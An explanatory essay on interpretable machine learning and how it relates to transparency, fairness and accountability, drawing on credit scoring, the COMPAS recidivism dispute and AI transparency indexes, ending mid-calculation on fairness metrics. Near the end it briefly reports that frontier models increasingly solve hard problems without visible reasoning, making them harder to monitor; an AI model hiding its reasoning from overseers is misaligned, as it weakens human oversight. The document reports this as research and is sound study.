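# Transparency, fairness and accountability as aims of interpretable machine learning

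## Background: interpretable machine learning and the aims attached to it

Researchers in interpretable machine learning try to make the workings of learned models understandable to people. A learned model is a formula whose numbers a computer has worked out from past examples, whereas older programs used rules that people wrote by hand. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how such a model produces its outputs. Researchers and policymakers often justify work on interpretability by appealing to three social aims: transparency, fairness and accountability.

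### A lender's scoring model

Take a lender deciding whom to offer a line of credit secured on the borrower's home. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, worked with data of this kind, about 10,000 anonymised applications from real homeowners, which the credit-scoring company FICO supplied for a public competition. Each application has 23 inputs from credit-bureau records, such as the average age of the applicant's accounts. It also has an outcome: whether the borrower fell at least 90 days behind on payments at any time in the 24 months after the account opened. (So the outcome exists only for people whom some lender accepted. Nobody knows how the rejected would have done.)

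During training, a computer adjusts the numbers in the model until its outputs fit the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The finished model takes a new applicant's 23 inputs and estimates the chance that this person will fall behind. To turn the estimate into a decision, the lender has to pick a threshold, say 20%, and refuse everyone whose estimate is above it. The choice of threshold depends on how the lender weighs a bad loan against a good customer turned away, and the training data do not determine this.

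Chen and colleagues designed an inherently interpretable model of credit risk, meaning one simple enough in form that people can follow its calculation directly. It assigns points according to the range each input falls in, adds them up within groups of related inputs, and then combines the group scores. One input is an outside agency's risk estimate, on which a higher number means a safer borrower. An estimate of 33 adds 1.799 points of risk, while an estimate of 78 subtracts 0.326. The researchers also constrained the training so that a better value on this input can never raise the predicted risk. They report evidence that the model need not be less accurate than more complex ones, though credit records with a couple of dozen tidy inputs are a favourable case for a simple model.

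Other lenders use models that nobody can follow in this way, such as large neural networks, and then apply a second method to produce a post-hoc explanation of the outputs. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, states that review articles have "universally failed" to distinguish explaining a black box from designing a model that needs no such explanation. The difference matters because a post-hoc explanation is separate from the model and can be wrong about it, whereas the calculation in a points table is itself the explanation.

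Credit agencies send consumers messages along with their scores. Chen and colleagues describe a consumer who is praised for using little credit and also warned that having fewer than five open accounts looks risky. They call the two messages seemingly contradictory, though both could be true of a single formula, since a person can open more accounts and still borrow little. But the formula is secret, so the consumer cannot tell how much each factor counts or how opening another account would change the score.

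Lipton (2016) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that FICO trains its credit models with logistic regression, a simple formula that converts a weighted sum of inputs into a probability, and gives interpretability as a reason for the choice. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, follow the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in separating two sources of opacity: a system can be a black box because its owner keeps it secret, or because it is too complex for anyone to understand. Publishing a system ends the secrecy but does little to make a complex system understandable. A model's type does not guarantee that people can read it, either. Lipton points out that an unwieldy list of rules or a very deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

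### What the main kinds of explanation produce

A feature attribution is a post-hoc explanation that assigns each input a share of the responsibility for a model's output. If the lender uses a complex model and refuses an applicant, the applicant might learn that heavy use of existing credit added nine percentage points to the estimated risk, that a short credit history added six, and that a clean payment record took off four. The two best-known methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs them through the model, and fits a weighted sum to the results. SHAP measures how the output shifts as each input's value becomes known, and averages over the different orders in which the inputs could be revealed. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) calls SHAP an industry standard, and warns that attributions of this type are sensitive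 to strong correlations among the inputs, which are common in credit records.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a lender that refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted them with £45,000. The method looks only for a small change that alters the decision, so it does not reveal the model's inner logic. There are usually several such changes, and the smallest may be useless to the applicant if it involves something nobody can alter. The explanation also describes only the model, and does not show that a person who earns more will be better at repaying.

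Mechanistic interpretability explains a neural network's behaviour through its weights and the intermediate values (activations) it computes between input and output. Lenders have begun to build large language models into mortgage processing, so the method is now relevant to lending. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Google's open model Gemma 3 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. The two versions in each pair differed only in the name, one typical of Black Americans and one of White Americans. Approval rates were almost equal, at 27.13% and 27.27%. Inside the network, however, the average difference in activations between the two versions grew from layer to layer and nearly vanished only at the last. The researchers then added that difference to the middle-layer activations for 32 White-name applications that the model had approved. At the highest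 setting, forty times the difference's natural size, the model refused almost all of them. Adding differences between names from the same racial group had far less effect.

This is evidence about which information a model carries and whether that information could sway a decision, but it does not give an applicant a reason they could use. The forty-fold push also does not show whether the signal has any effect at its ordinary strength, and the equal approval rates suggest that it had none in this test. Tripathy and Buckmann searched for a distinct "race" feature with sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting activations into separately meaningful parts, and found none.

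Equal treatment of names also does not rule out bias through other inputs. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) tested four open language models on financially identical applications from minority and White neighbourhoods. Three refused the applications from minority neighbourhoods significantly more often, by up to 20.6 percentage points. Neighbourhoods and colleges can both serve as proxies, inputs that carry information about race without naming it. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) reports that a language model's internal signal for race peaks sharply at the word that names the applicant's college.

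### How the three aims came to stand together

The label comes from a series of workshops. Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas ran one in Montreal on 12 December 2014, titled *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, or FAT/ML, at the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. The abstract on the NeurIPS site draws on a White House report on big data from earlier that year, which had warned of discrimination without discriminatory intent and of an "impenetrable set of algorithms". The organisers asked how to remove discriminatory bias while keeping accuracy high, how to design expressive classifiers that people can easily interpret, whether a classifier stays accurate once the public knows which signal it relies on, and how to test an existing classifier for compliance with a policy. Only the second question is about interpretability, and the abstract does not make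 the others depend on it.

Civic Tech Field Guide's *Fairness Accountability and Transparency in Machine Learning community compilation* (2021) lists the community's worries as non-discrimination, due process and understandability, which correspond to fairness, accountability and transparency. It adds the fear that officials and firms will justify their decisions by saying "the algorithm made me do it".

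*Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*, by Diakopoulos, Friedler and colleagues from the same circle, instead makes accountability the overall aim and lists five principles under it: responsibility, explainability, accuracy, auditability and fairness. Transparency is not a separate principle. Explainability and auditability each cover part of it, and a lender could satisfy either without satisfying the other. Under explainability, a firm should be able to explain its decisions in non-technical terms to the people they affect. Under auditability, it should disclose enough for outsiders to probe the system.

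The workshops grew into a conference, FAT*, which first met at New York University in February 2018 with 17 peer-reviewed papers. According to ACM FAccT, as the conference is now called, it joined the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computer scientists, in 2019 and took its present name after the 2020 meeting. For the ninth meeting, held in Montréal in June 2026, ACM FAccT's *Reflections on the FAccT 2026 Review Process* (2026) reports a record 985 submissions and 325 accepted papers. The organisers sort these into six areas, including law and policy, evaluation, and system development, but none is named after fairness, accountability or transparency.

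Researchers have paid more attention to fairness than to transparency or accountability. In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) read and classified the papers from the FAccT conference between 2018 and 2021. They found that 69% dealt with fairness, 26% with transparency and 26% with accountability, with some papers counted under more than one. The most common subject within transparency was explainability. Work on accountability mostly proposed auditing tools and industry standards and offered little on regulation or enforcing compliance, so in much of this literature accountability meant firms checking themselves.

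### Two early accounts of the demand for interpretability

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) traces the need for interpretability to "incompleteness", meaning that some things people want from a system are hard to express as a quantity that a computer can optimise or a tester can measure. A lender may want a fair loan classifier but have a notion of fairness that is too abstract to encode. Even a lender who has encoded protection for particular groups may have missed a bias that nobody anticipated. If people can see the system's reasoning, they can check it against the aim they could not formalise.

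Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. A tracker's estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can quantify that uncertainty and reason with it, so no explanation is necessary. Explanations are also unnecessary when mistakes do little harm or when long use has validated the method. Doshi-Velez and Kim give postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as examples of systems that operate without explanations.

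Doshi-Velez and Kim observed that once researchers had formal criteria for fairness and for privacy, rigorous work on both flourished without interpretability. A lender who can state exactly which equality it wants between groups can measure that equality in the decisions without examining how the model works. Interpretability is useful for concerns that the formal criteria leave out, but only if readers recognise an objectionable pattern when they see it. Doshi-Velez and Kim did not test whether readers do, but they proposed that researchers should, by judging explanations in real tasks on results such as errors found or discrimination reduced. They also suspected that different purposes call for different explanations. A search for bias needs a view of the model's general patterns, whereas an applicant who wants a justification needs the reasons for one decision.

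Lipton starts from much the same gap, between the score a model optimises and what people want from it in use, but is more suspicious of the word "interpretability". Lipton found the literature's motives for interpretability "diverse and occasionally discordant", and sorted them into five groups: trust, the discovery of causes, transfer to new conditions, useful information for human decision-makers, and fair and ethical decisions. Some of these motives do not hold up when examined. For example, if trust means confidence that a model predicts well, a sufficiently accurate model already deserves it and interpretation adds nothing.

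Other aims conflict with each other. Applicants who know how a credit score works can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits without changing their spending or their ability to repay. If enough of them do so, the score predicts less well. Doctors may trust a simple model more, though a complex one might help their patients more. An explanation that a firm has tuned to satisfy its audience may be plausible but false. Lipton compares this to college admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised racial or gender discrimination. An applicant who wants to contest a decision needs reasons specific enough to be proved wrong, and a way to get the decision changed if they are. Lipton found that little of the published work on interpretability even mentioned the need for a way to change decisions.

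Lipton proposes that anyone who calls a model interpretable should define the term and show that the model or the explanation meets the definition. It is useful to do the same for the aims. Transparency means that information about a system is available, either in the weaker sense that somebody discloses it or in the stronger sense that people can understand it. (Lipton uses the word only for understanding the mechanism.) Fairness means that a system does not treat people differently without justification, either in what they receive or in how the decision is made. Accountability is a relation in which an actor, such as the lender, must explain and justify its conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences.

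Interpretability may relate differently to transparency, fairness and accountability. It might be part of an aim, in which case a lender whose model nobody can understand falls short of that aim for that reason alone. It might instead be a means to the aim. Whether it helps would then be an empirical question, and an audit of outcomes or a working appeals desk might serve the aim better. Or it might be neither, if understanding the model brings the lender's customers no closer to the aim.

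## Transparency, and why it is treated as the easiest aim

Of the three aims, transparency is most closely tied to interpretability, because in its stronger sense it includes understanding the model. But people also call a lender transparent for doing much less, and most of the reasons for thinking transparency is easy apply only to these weaker senses.

### Four things called transparency

A lender can disclose that it uses a model, or publish the model's code, weights or documentation. It can also use an inherently interpretable model, so that people can follow the calculation, or explain a particular decision to the applicant. People call all four transparency. The first two make information available but don't ensure that anyone understands it. An inherently interpretable model is intelligible even if only the firm can see it. An explanation of one decision should be both available and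 intelligible, but it covers a single case and may be wrong about the model.

Any of these can exist without the others. If the home-credit lender states on its forms that a computer model assesses applications and releases nothing more, applicants know that there is a model but nothing else about it. If the lender posts the code and weights of a large neural network online but doesn't mention the model on its forms, engineers can download and run the network but cannot follow its calculation, and applicants don't know that it affects them. If the lender instead scores applications with a one-page points table that it keeps private, its loan officers can follow every step, but the public does not know that the table exists. The lender can also tell a refused applicant that an income of £45,000 would have changed the result, without disclosing that a program calculated the figure.

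Mei, Saxon and colleagues, including Lipton, list further definitions of transparency in *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (2023), ranging from how a firm collects data to whether outsiders can reproduce a system's performance. They complain that policymakers demand transparency in vague terms and that engineers then build things that may not address the concern behind the demand.

### The argument for transparency before fairness

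Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) argue in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* that the public should insist on transparency in US criminal justice algorithms before other forms of fairness. By transparency they mean that anyone can see the formula and that it is simple enough to follow. Much of the criticism of these algorithms had focused on the fairness of COMPAS, a score that judges and parole boards use to estimate whether a person will commit another crime. COMPAS draws on a questionnaire with up to 137 variables, and Northpointe, the company that owns it, keeps the formula secret.

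The argument starts from the debate on fairness, for which researchers have proposed many definitions. Several of these are mathematically incompatible, and nobody has shown that one of them is correct. Rudin and colleagues conclude that the pursuit of fairness is "ultimately stagnating".

Rudin and colleagues call transparency, by contrast, "readily obtainable". Their evidence is that, on several datasets, simple models based on age and the number of past crimes predict reoffending as accurately as complicated ones. A judge could memorise such a model and apply it without a calculator. They reject the usual defence of trade secrets, that companies need them as a reward for research, because academics have always been willing to build these models for free. The claim that transparency is easy to obtain is well supported for reoffending, where the useful inputs are a few facts from a person's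 record, but it does not carry over to models that take free text or images as input.

They then argue that people can debate any definition of fairness more easily when they can see the model. Their example is a very simple rule that predicts an arrest within two years for everyone aged 24 or under and no arrest for anyone older. In records from Broward County, Florida, the median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for White defendants. The rule therefore wrongly labels Black people as future offenders at a rate about 10% higher, and wrongly clears White people more often by about the same margin. The news organisation ProPublica had accused COMPAS of bias because of similar gaps, which it measured from scores and outcomes alone. Measuring a gap therefore doesn't require the formula, but seeing the formula shows what causes it. With a one-line rule, everyone can see the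 cause, and the argument can move on to whether age is an acceptable reason for detaining someone.

The last premise is that transparency is itself a kind of procedural fairness. A parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez after a miscalculated COMPAS score. He later found the error on the form, but without the formula he could not show that it had affected the score, so he could not get the decision changed. Rudin and colleagues consider it unfair to decide the course of someone's life with an error-prone system and give that person no right to a clear explanation that they can check.

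Some of these premises support the conclusion better than others. Fairness is no less important because it is hard to define, and a court could publish a simple formula that is plainly unjust. If transparency matters because it helps people argue about fairness, it is a means to fairness and can hardly be more important than it. The Rodríguez case supports the conclusion more strongly, because the prisoner suffered a wrong that equality between groups would not have put right.

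A lender can satisfy all four senses of transparency at once by announcing that it uses a points table, publishing the table, and sending each applicant a filled-in copy. It generally cannot satisfy all the leading definitions of fairness at once. This difference remains even if, as a sceptic might argue, "transparency" has as many meanings as "fairness" and also lacks a clear definition.

### The COMPAS reconstruction

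To show the problems secrecy causes, Rudin and colleagues tried to work out part of the COMPAS formula from its outputs. They used the Broward County data that ProPublica had published and added probation records from the county clerk's office. The two main COMPAS scores, for general and violent reoffending, draw on five scales based on 40 questionnaire items. The researchers could compute 15 of these items but had none of the 22 on education, work and drug use.

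Northpointe's guide for practitioners prints the violence score as a weighted sum:

violence score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × (age at first arrest) + w₃ × (history of violence) + w₄ × (education and work) + w₅ × (history of noncompliance)

The form of the equation can be tested even though the guide does not give the weights. If someone's first arrest is the current one, their age at first arrest equals their age. If they also score zero on the other scales, the formula reduces to −(w₁ + w₂) × age. Everyone else of the same age must score higher, since an earlier first arrest or a worse history can only add to the total. So on a plot of scores against age, the lowest points should form a straight line sloping down.

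The researchers estimate that the violence score drops by 0.205 for each year of age up to about 22, by 0.070 a year from then until about 35, by 0.040 a year until about 48, and by 0.026 a year after that. A year of age therefore counts roughly eight times as much at 20 as at 50. The decline in the general reoffending score also slows with age, but less sharply. The estimates for each score are based on about 100 people.

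This matters for the dispute with ProPublica, which reported in 2016 that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Part of its evidence was a regression, a statistical model that estimates how much each factor contributes when the others are held constant. In that regression, Black defendants received higher scores than White defendants of similar age, sex and criminal history. But it grouped ages into three broad bands and treated everyone within a band alike. Young people score much higher than slightly older people in the same band, and the Black defendants were younger on average, so the apparent effect of race could have been due to age. Rudin and colleagues reran the regression and also got a large effect for race, but they dispute what it means.

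In their own test, they subtracted the estimated age curve from each score and checked whether race helped to predict what was left. It helped very little. With the best-performing method, adding race cut the typical error from 0.521 to 0.506 for general reoffending and from 0.452 to 0.443 for violence. They conclude that COMPAS depends weakly on race, if at all, after accounting for age and criminal history.

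Rudin and colleagues also reject ProPublica's evidence on error rates. They argue that ProPublica, by controlling for age and criminal history in its regression, implied that a score based only on those two things would be fair. This argument is weaker. The reconstruction undermines the regression, but unequal error rates are a fact about outcomes, whatever curve the formula uses for age. A person can object to them and also want to know whether race has a separate effect.

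The researchers acknowledge that much of this is conjecture, because only Northpointe knows the real formula and their hypotheses "cannot be verified". Their method assumes that at most ages the data include someone with the lowest possible value on every scale, which they could not check for the scales on which they had no data. They also found people with long records and very low scores, including one with 22 arrests and 40 charges whom COMPAS placed in the lowest category for violence. They could not tell whether somebody had mistyped an answer, the formula had left something out, or the score was what Northpointe intended. Mistyping is fairly likely. If clerks got 1% of entries wrong, a form with 137 entries would contain more than one error on average.

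### Six commentaries and a rejoinder

The *Harvard Data Science Review* published six invited commentaries on the article. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) replied to them in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*.

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for Northpointe. According to the rejoinder, they objected that the guide described the score only informally and that explaining how COMPAS transforms its variables was beyond its scope. Rudin and colleagues answered that the guide prints an equation, and took the reply as a sign that Northpointe does transform age, as they had guessed. Jackson and Mendoza also correctly pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the researchers had counted charges. When the researchers repeated the analysis with arrests, they found a somewhat clearer relationship between criminal history and the general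 score, which casts doubt on their earlier finding that the score hardly depends on criminal history. The mistake supports their larger argument, since outsiders with good data and good methods had misread a secret model and needed its owner to correct them.

The same exchange shows that a system can have some of the four kinds of transparency and lack others. Northpointe stated that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to the variables, logic and scoring process. It also described the model as logistic regression with a small number of transformed inputs, which people might well be able to follow. The defendant gets neither the formula nor the calculation. In Wisconsin, a report to the sentencing court that includes a COMPAS score must carry a written notice that the company has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors. So the defendant learns that the court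 has used a model and that the model is secret. Rudin and colleagues report that Northpointe was trying to make the model public under a patent.

Brandon Garrett, a law professor, pointed out that the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed this arrangement on the grounds that the score was only advisory and judges could discount it. But the judge knows no more than the defence about how the score is calculated. Rudin and colleagues add that a judge who does not know how many points a defendant received for age cannot sensibly take points off for, say, a place on a drug treatment programme.

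Sarah Desmarais, a psychologist, thought that COMPAS was getting too much attention, given its obvious flaws and the many better tools available. The existence of those tools complicates the claim that transparency is easy to obtain. If courts could have used a public formula but kept using a secret one, the obstacle was not technical, and further evidence that simple models are accurate will not remove it.

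The most substantial disagreement came from the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova. In *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment* (2020), she agrees that transparency is important but denies that a simple public formula is enough, because "algorithms do not do very much". They inform decisions that people make. A judge weighs the risk of reoffending against other considerations in a way that no equation describes, so publishing the score's formula does not make that part of the decision any clearer.

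Chouldechova also cited two well-known audits, one of a health-care algorithm and one of commercial face-analysis software, in which auditors had found unfairness using simple statistics on outputs, without examining the model's inner workings. Rudin and colleagues replied that interpretability is desirable for other reasons, such as catching typing errors and helping judges combine a score with outside information. Their reply is fair, but they defended transparency as protection for the individual defendant and conceded that people can sometimes find bias against a group without it.

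Another objection was that simplicity may itself reduce fairness. Chouldechova pointed to work by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who showed mathematically that making a simple model more complex can improve both its accuracy and its fairness. Rudin and colleagues countered that a dataset usually permits many different models of about equal accuracy, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. They argued that one of these models may be both simple and fair, and that a developer should look for it before settling for a complex one. Both sides can be right, and developers have to check for each dataset whether such a model exists.

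### Other reasons why transparency looks easy

Anyone can check whether a firm has published its documentation without taking a view about justice, but checking whether a model is fair requires choosing a definition of fairness first. Deepak P, Sanil V and Jose (2021), in *On Fairness and Interpretability*, make a similar point about intelligibility. People disagree over whether an explanation is clear, but the disagreement is "politically neutral", and a firm can settle it by testing several versions on users. Disagreements over fairness tend to follow political lines. A reviewer can also judge an explanation one decision at a time, while assessing fairness often requires the whole distribution of decisions.

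Deepak P and colleagues give another reason to expect private firms to prefer interpretability to fairness. They argue that an understandable product wins users' trust and a fair one may not, at least in the short term, but they have no data on what firms do. If they are right, firms may work on interpretability only as much as winning trust requires.

Transparency is also the most common principle in published AI ethics guidelines. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) reviewed 84 such documents from companies, governments, professional bodies and others. No principle appeared in all of them, but transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, and responsibility, which included accountability, in 60.

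Transparency leads fairness by only five documents, and that lead depends on a broad definition. Jobin and colleagues counted explainability, interpretability, communication, disclosure and "showing" as transparency, so the principles from the FAT/ML circle would count for explainability alone. The guidelines also differ on what an organisation should disclose. Some list the source code, and others list the uses of data, the system's limitations, the laws that apply, the money invested, or the likely effects. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations tend to propose audits, while private firms mostly propose technical solutions.

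Jobin and colleagues suggest that transparency may be so popular because it is more a "proethical" condition, one that helps or hinders other principles, than an ethical principle itself. People who want safety, fairness or legal certainty can all support transparency as a step towards their goal. That would explain why so many organisations endorse transparency but mean such different things by it.

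### How much AI firms publish

If publishing documents were easy and suited firms, we would expect them to publish a lot. The Foundation Model Transparency Index tests this for developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and similar products. Each year researchers score companies on 100 indicators, almost all of which measure whether the company has disclosed something, such as its main sources of training data, the computing power it used, how it tested for risks, or how many people use the product.

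*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, came out in December 2025 and scored 13 companies, with an average of 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. The 2024 and 2025 averages are not directly comparable, because the researchers made several indicators stricter and added companies (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Some of the decline is real, however. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it used for training, but it did not in 2025. The proportion of companies that agreed to submit a report when asked fell from 74% to 30%.

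IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. Wan and colleagues infer that scores mainly reflect how much priority a company gives to transparency. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to other businesses. Five of the largest developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) scored in the middle of the table, and Wan and colleagues suggest that such firms want to avoid an embarrassing score but have no reason to seek a very good one. The idea that transparency suits firms is therefore only partly right, because it suits them to publish only some things, which they choose themselves.

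Releasing a model's weights does not guarantee a high score on the index. DeepSeek and Alibaba both let anyone download their models, but they scored 32 and 26. Most of the industry does badly on the index, and even a perfect score would not mean that anybody understood the models, because the index measures disclosure. None of its 100 indicators measures whether a person can follow how a model gets from a question to an answer.

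### Seeing without understanding

Publication also fails if the people who receive the information cannot use it. In *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) use the public-finance scholar David Heald's distinction between nominal and effective transparency. An organisation that opens all its files achieves only nominal transparency if nobody outside has the knowledge or time to understand them. It can even do this deliberately, by releasing so much that no one finds the page that matters. Privacy notices are a familiar example. Mei and colleagues observe that firms write them in legal jargon and let users accept or decline. Some users feel that they have no choice, while others wrongly believe that they control their data.

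In the best-known critique along these lines, *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford (2016) object that people sometimes equate being able to see a system with being able to know how it works and govern it. They set out ten limitations of transparency as an ideal. Murray-Rust and colleagues summarise the problems as confusing seeing with knowing, assuming that a system will stay the same while people look at it, and misjudging the position of the viewers, over whom others may hold power. Each of these problems could undermine the lender's published points table. An applicant might read it and not grasp how the groups of inputs combine, the lender might retrain the model a month later, or the applicant might fully understand the table, see that it is unjust, and have nobody to complain to.

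These objections are conceptual, but some evidence supports them. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite experimental work in which giving people a clear model did not improve the decisions they made with it. The objections have less force against the Rodríguez case. Rodríguez did not need to govern COMPAS or understand the whole system around it. The formula and someone who could calculate the score would have been enough to prove that a wrong entry had changed it.

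The usefulness of transparency therefore depends largely on who receives the information. *Transparent to whom* concludes that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience for the information. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, recommend that AI companies begin by asking who will read a disclosure and what decision it might inform. They give the example of Anthropic's reports on misuse of its models, which the company writes for governments, security teams and other developers. (Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which publishes recommendations on disclosure, and Allison-Hope advises it.) Such reports can be useful to a security team without helping a borrower who has been refused a loan.

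### When transparency does harm

*Challenges for Transparency* (Weller, 2017) argues that more transparency can make things worse. It lists eight types of transparency by purpose. Six are broadly good for society if the explanations are faithful, meaning that they convey how the system works and hide nothing important. These include helping a developer find faults, letting a user challenge a decision, and letting a regulator trace what went wrong after an accident. In the other two, a firm gives users explanations for its own benefit, either to make them comfortable so that they keep using the system or to get them to do something the firm wants, such as buy a product.

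An explanation of this sort may not need any content. Weller recounts a 1978 experiment in which researchers asked to jump the queue at a library photocopier. When they gave no reason, 60% of people let them in. When they said they were in a rush, 94% did. When they said they needed to make copies, which is no reason at all, 93% did. People may well be more careful over a refused loan, but if a decision has many true explanations, the firm can pick the one that serves it best without saying anything empty or false.

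Disclosure can also do harm when it is complete and honest. Weller's example is Braess's paradox, a puzzle about road traffic. In an illustrative case, six cars travel from one town to another by two routes, three on each, and every journey takes 83 minutes. The delay on each road grows with the number of cars. A link road joins the two routes, but the drivers do not know about it. Once they learn of it, each driver has a reason to use it, and the cars spread across three routes. This puts four cars instead of three on each of the two roads most prone to congestion. Every journey now takes 92 minutes, and no driver can do better by switching routes.

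The puzzle proves that this can happen, but not how often it does. The closest example in lending is Lipton's, in which applicants raise their credit limits to improve their scores. The problem is more serious when people can change the inputs, as borrowers can with their credit limits. Defendants cannot change their age or past convictions, so a court can publish a formula based on those with little risk that defendants will manipulate it.

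Weller's other example concerns discrimination. In a computer simulation of competing groups, individuals could see which group others belonged to, and over time nearly all of them came to cooperate with their own group and cheat the rest. Weller reads this as a case where transparency produces unfairness. However, this transparency is about the people being judged, so the example is relevant to whether a lender should know an applicant's race. It has little to do with whether the applicant should know how the lender's model works.

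Transparency can also conflict with privacy. Weller notes that a machine-learning system consists of algorithms and data, and that access to only one may reveal little. To publish both, a lender would have to release the records of past borrowers. A simple formula largely avoids this problem because readers can apply it without the records used to build it, though they would still need data to check how well it works.

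More generally, Weller warns against treating transparency as a goal when it is only a means. Engineers could spend years making a self-driving car's reasoning understandable when the same effort, put directly into safety, would save more lives. If a car passes demanding tests and accidents are very rare, it may be right to allow it on the road without fully understanding how it works. This argument applies to transparency as a means to safety, but not to someone like Rodríguez, who had a claim to see the calculation whether or not COMPAS was accurate on average.

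### Which kinds are easy

Disclosing that a system is in use is easy, because it takes only a sentence on a form and anyone can check that the sentence is there. Publishing code and documentation is also technically easy. Firms hold back mostly because of their incentives, though there are some genuine worries about privacy and gaming. A law could change those incentives more easily than it could supply readers able to use what firms publish.

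Whether people can follow a model's calculation depends on the task. Developers can already build an inherently interpretable model when a few recorded facts predict the outcome about as well as anything can, as with reoffending and perhaps credit. Rudin and colleagues are right that little besides habit and commercial interest prevents this. Large neural networks can't readily be made transparent in this way. Language models give a partial view by writing out their reasoning, but that view is narrowing. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

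An explanation of a single decision is the most deceptive case, because a program can attach one to any output in moments, but making sure that it is faithful to the model is difficult when nobody can follow the model. The photocopier experiment also suggests that people may not notice when an explanation is empty. Mei and colleagues point out that the same difficulty affects documentation, since a firm whose own experts do not know how a system produces its outputs cannot give an honest and complete description of it. Firms can disclose a great deal without any progress in interpretability, but they need that progress to make a complex model intelligible or to vouch for an explanation of what it did.

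## Fairness, and what understanding a model adds to it

Rudin and colleagues put transparency first partly because researchers cannot agree on what fairness is. Most of the disagreement concerns a handful of definitions, and nobody has to understand a model to check whether it meets the ones researchers use most.

### Six definitions

Suppose the home-credit lender has applicants from two groups. Its model flags people as likely to default, meaning to fall seriously behind on payments, and the lender refuses everyone flagged. "Fair" could mean at least six things here.

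| Definition | What it requires | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Equal approval rates | The lender approves the same share of each group | Decisions and group membership |
| Equal error rates | The lender wrongly refuses the same share of good borrowers in each group, and wrongly approves the same share of defaulters | Decisions, group membership, and who would have repaid |
| Equal predictive value | Of the applicants the lender refuses, the same share in each group would have defaulted | Decisions, group membership, and who would have repaid |
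| Individual fairness | Similar applicants get similar decisions | Applications, decisions, and a measure of similarity |
| Procedural fairness | The lender reaches its decisions in a fair way | Knowledge of the process |
| Informational fairness | The lender gives each applicant an adequate explanation of the process and the result | The explanation, and enough knowledge of the process to tell whether it is true |

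Equal approval rates, equal error rates and equal predictive value are all forms of group fairness. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) calls such criteria "oblivious" because they depend only on how often each combination of prediction, group and outcome occurs. With two groups and yes-or-no predictions and outcomes, there are eight combinations, so an auditor needs only eight proportions and can estimate them accurately from a decent sample. The auditor does not need to see the application forms or the model.

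A lender can check its approval rates from its own records. But it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it cannot calculate its model's error rates or predictive value. It could estimate them, for instance from people it refused who then borrowed elsewhere, but understanding the model does not supply the missing repayment outcomes.

Individual fairness means treating similar people similarly. Checking it requires more than outcome statistics, but it does not require understanding the model. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) describes one check, which compares each person's result with the average result of the people most like them. Deciding who is alike is difficult. In an example the paper takes from earlier work, the most talented members of a minority study science and the less talented go into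 finance, while the reverse is true in the rest of the population. An employer who treats all finance graduates as similar will then pick the less talented members of the minority. It is also easy to satisfy individual fairness in a useless way, for example by refusing every loan applicant.

Only procedural and informational fairness require knowledge of how the lender decides to assess. If a refused applicant gets a courteous letter with false reasons, somebody has to know the real reasons to see that the explanation is inadequate.

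### Why the definitions conflict

The group definitions cannot all hold at once except in special cases. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows this for error rates and predictive value with one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group who would default. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of good borrowers whom the lender refuses. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of would-be defaulters whom it approves. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted. Chouldechova writes about crime, where a "positive" is a prediction that someone will reoffend. The equation comes from counting and holds for each group separately.

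Suppose the PPV is 0.6 and the FNR is 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 applicants, Group X and Group Y. In Group X the base rate is 50%, so 500 people would default, and the lender refuses 300 of them. Those 300 are 60% of all refusals, so the lender refuses 500 people in total, including 200 who would have repaid. Group X has 500 people who would repay, so the false positive rate is 40%.

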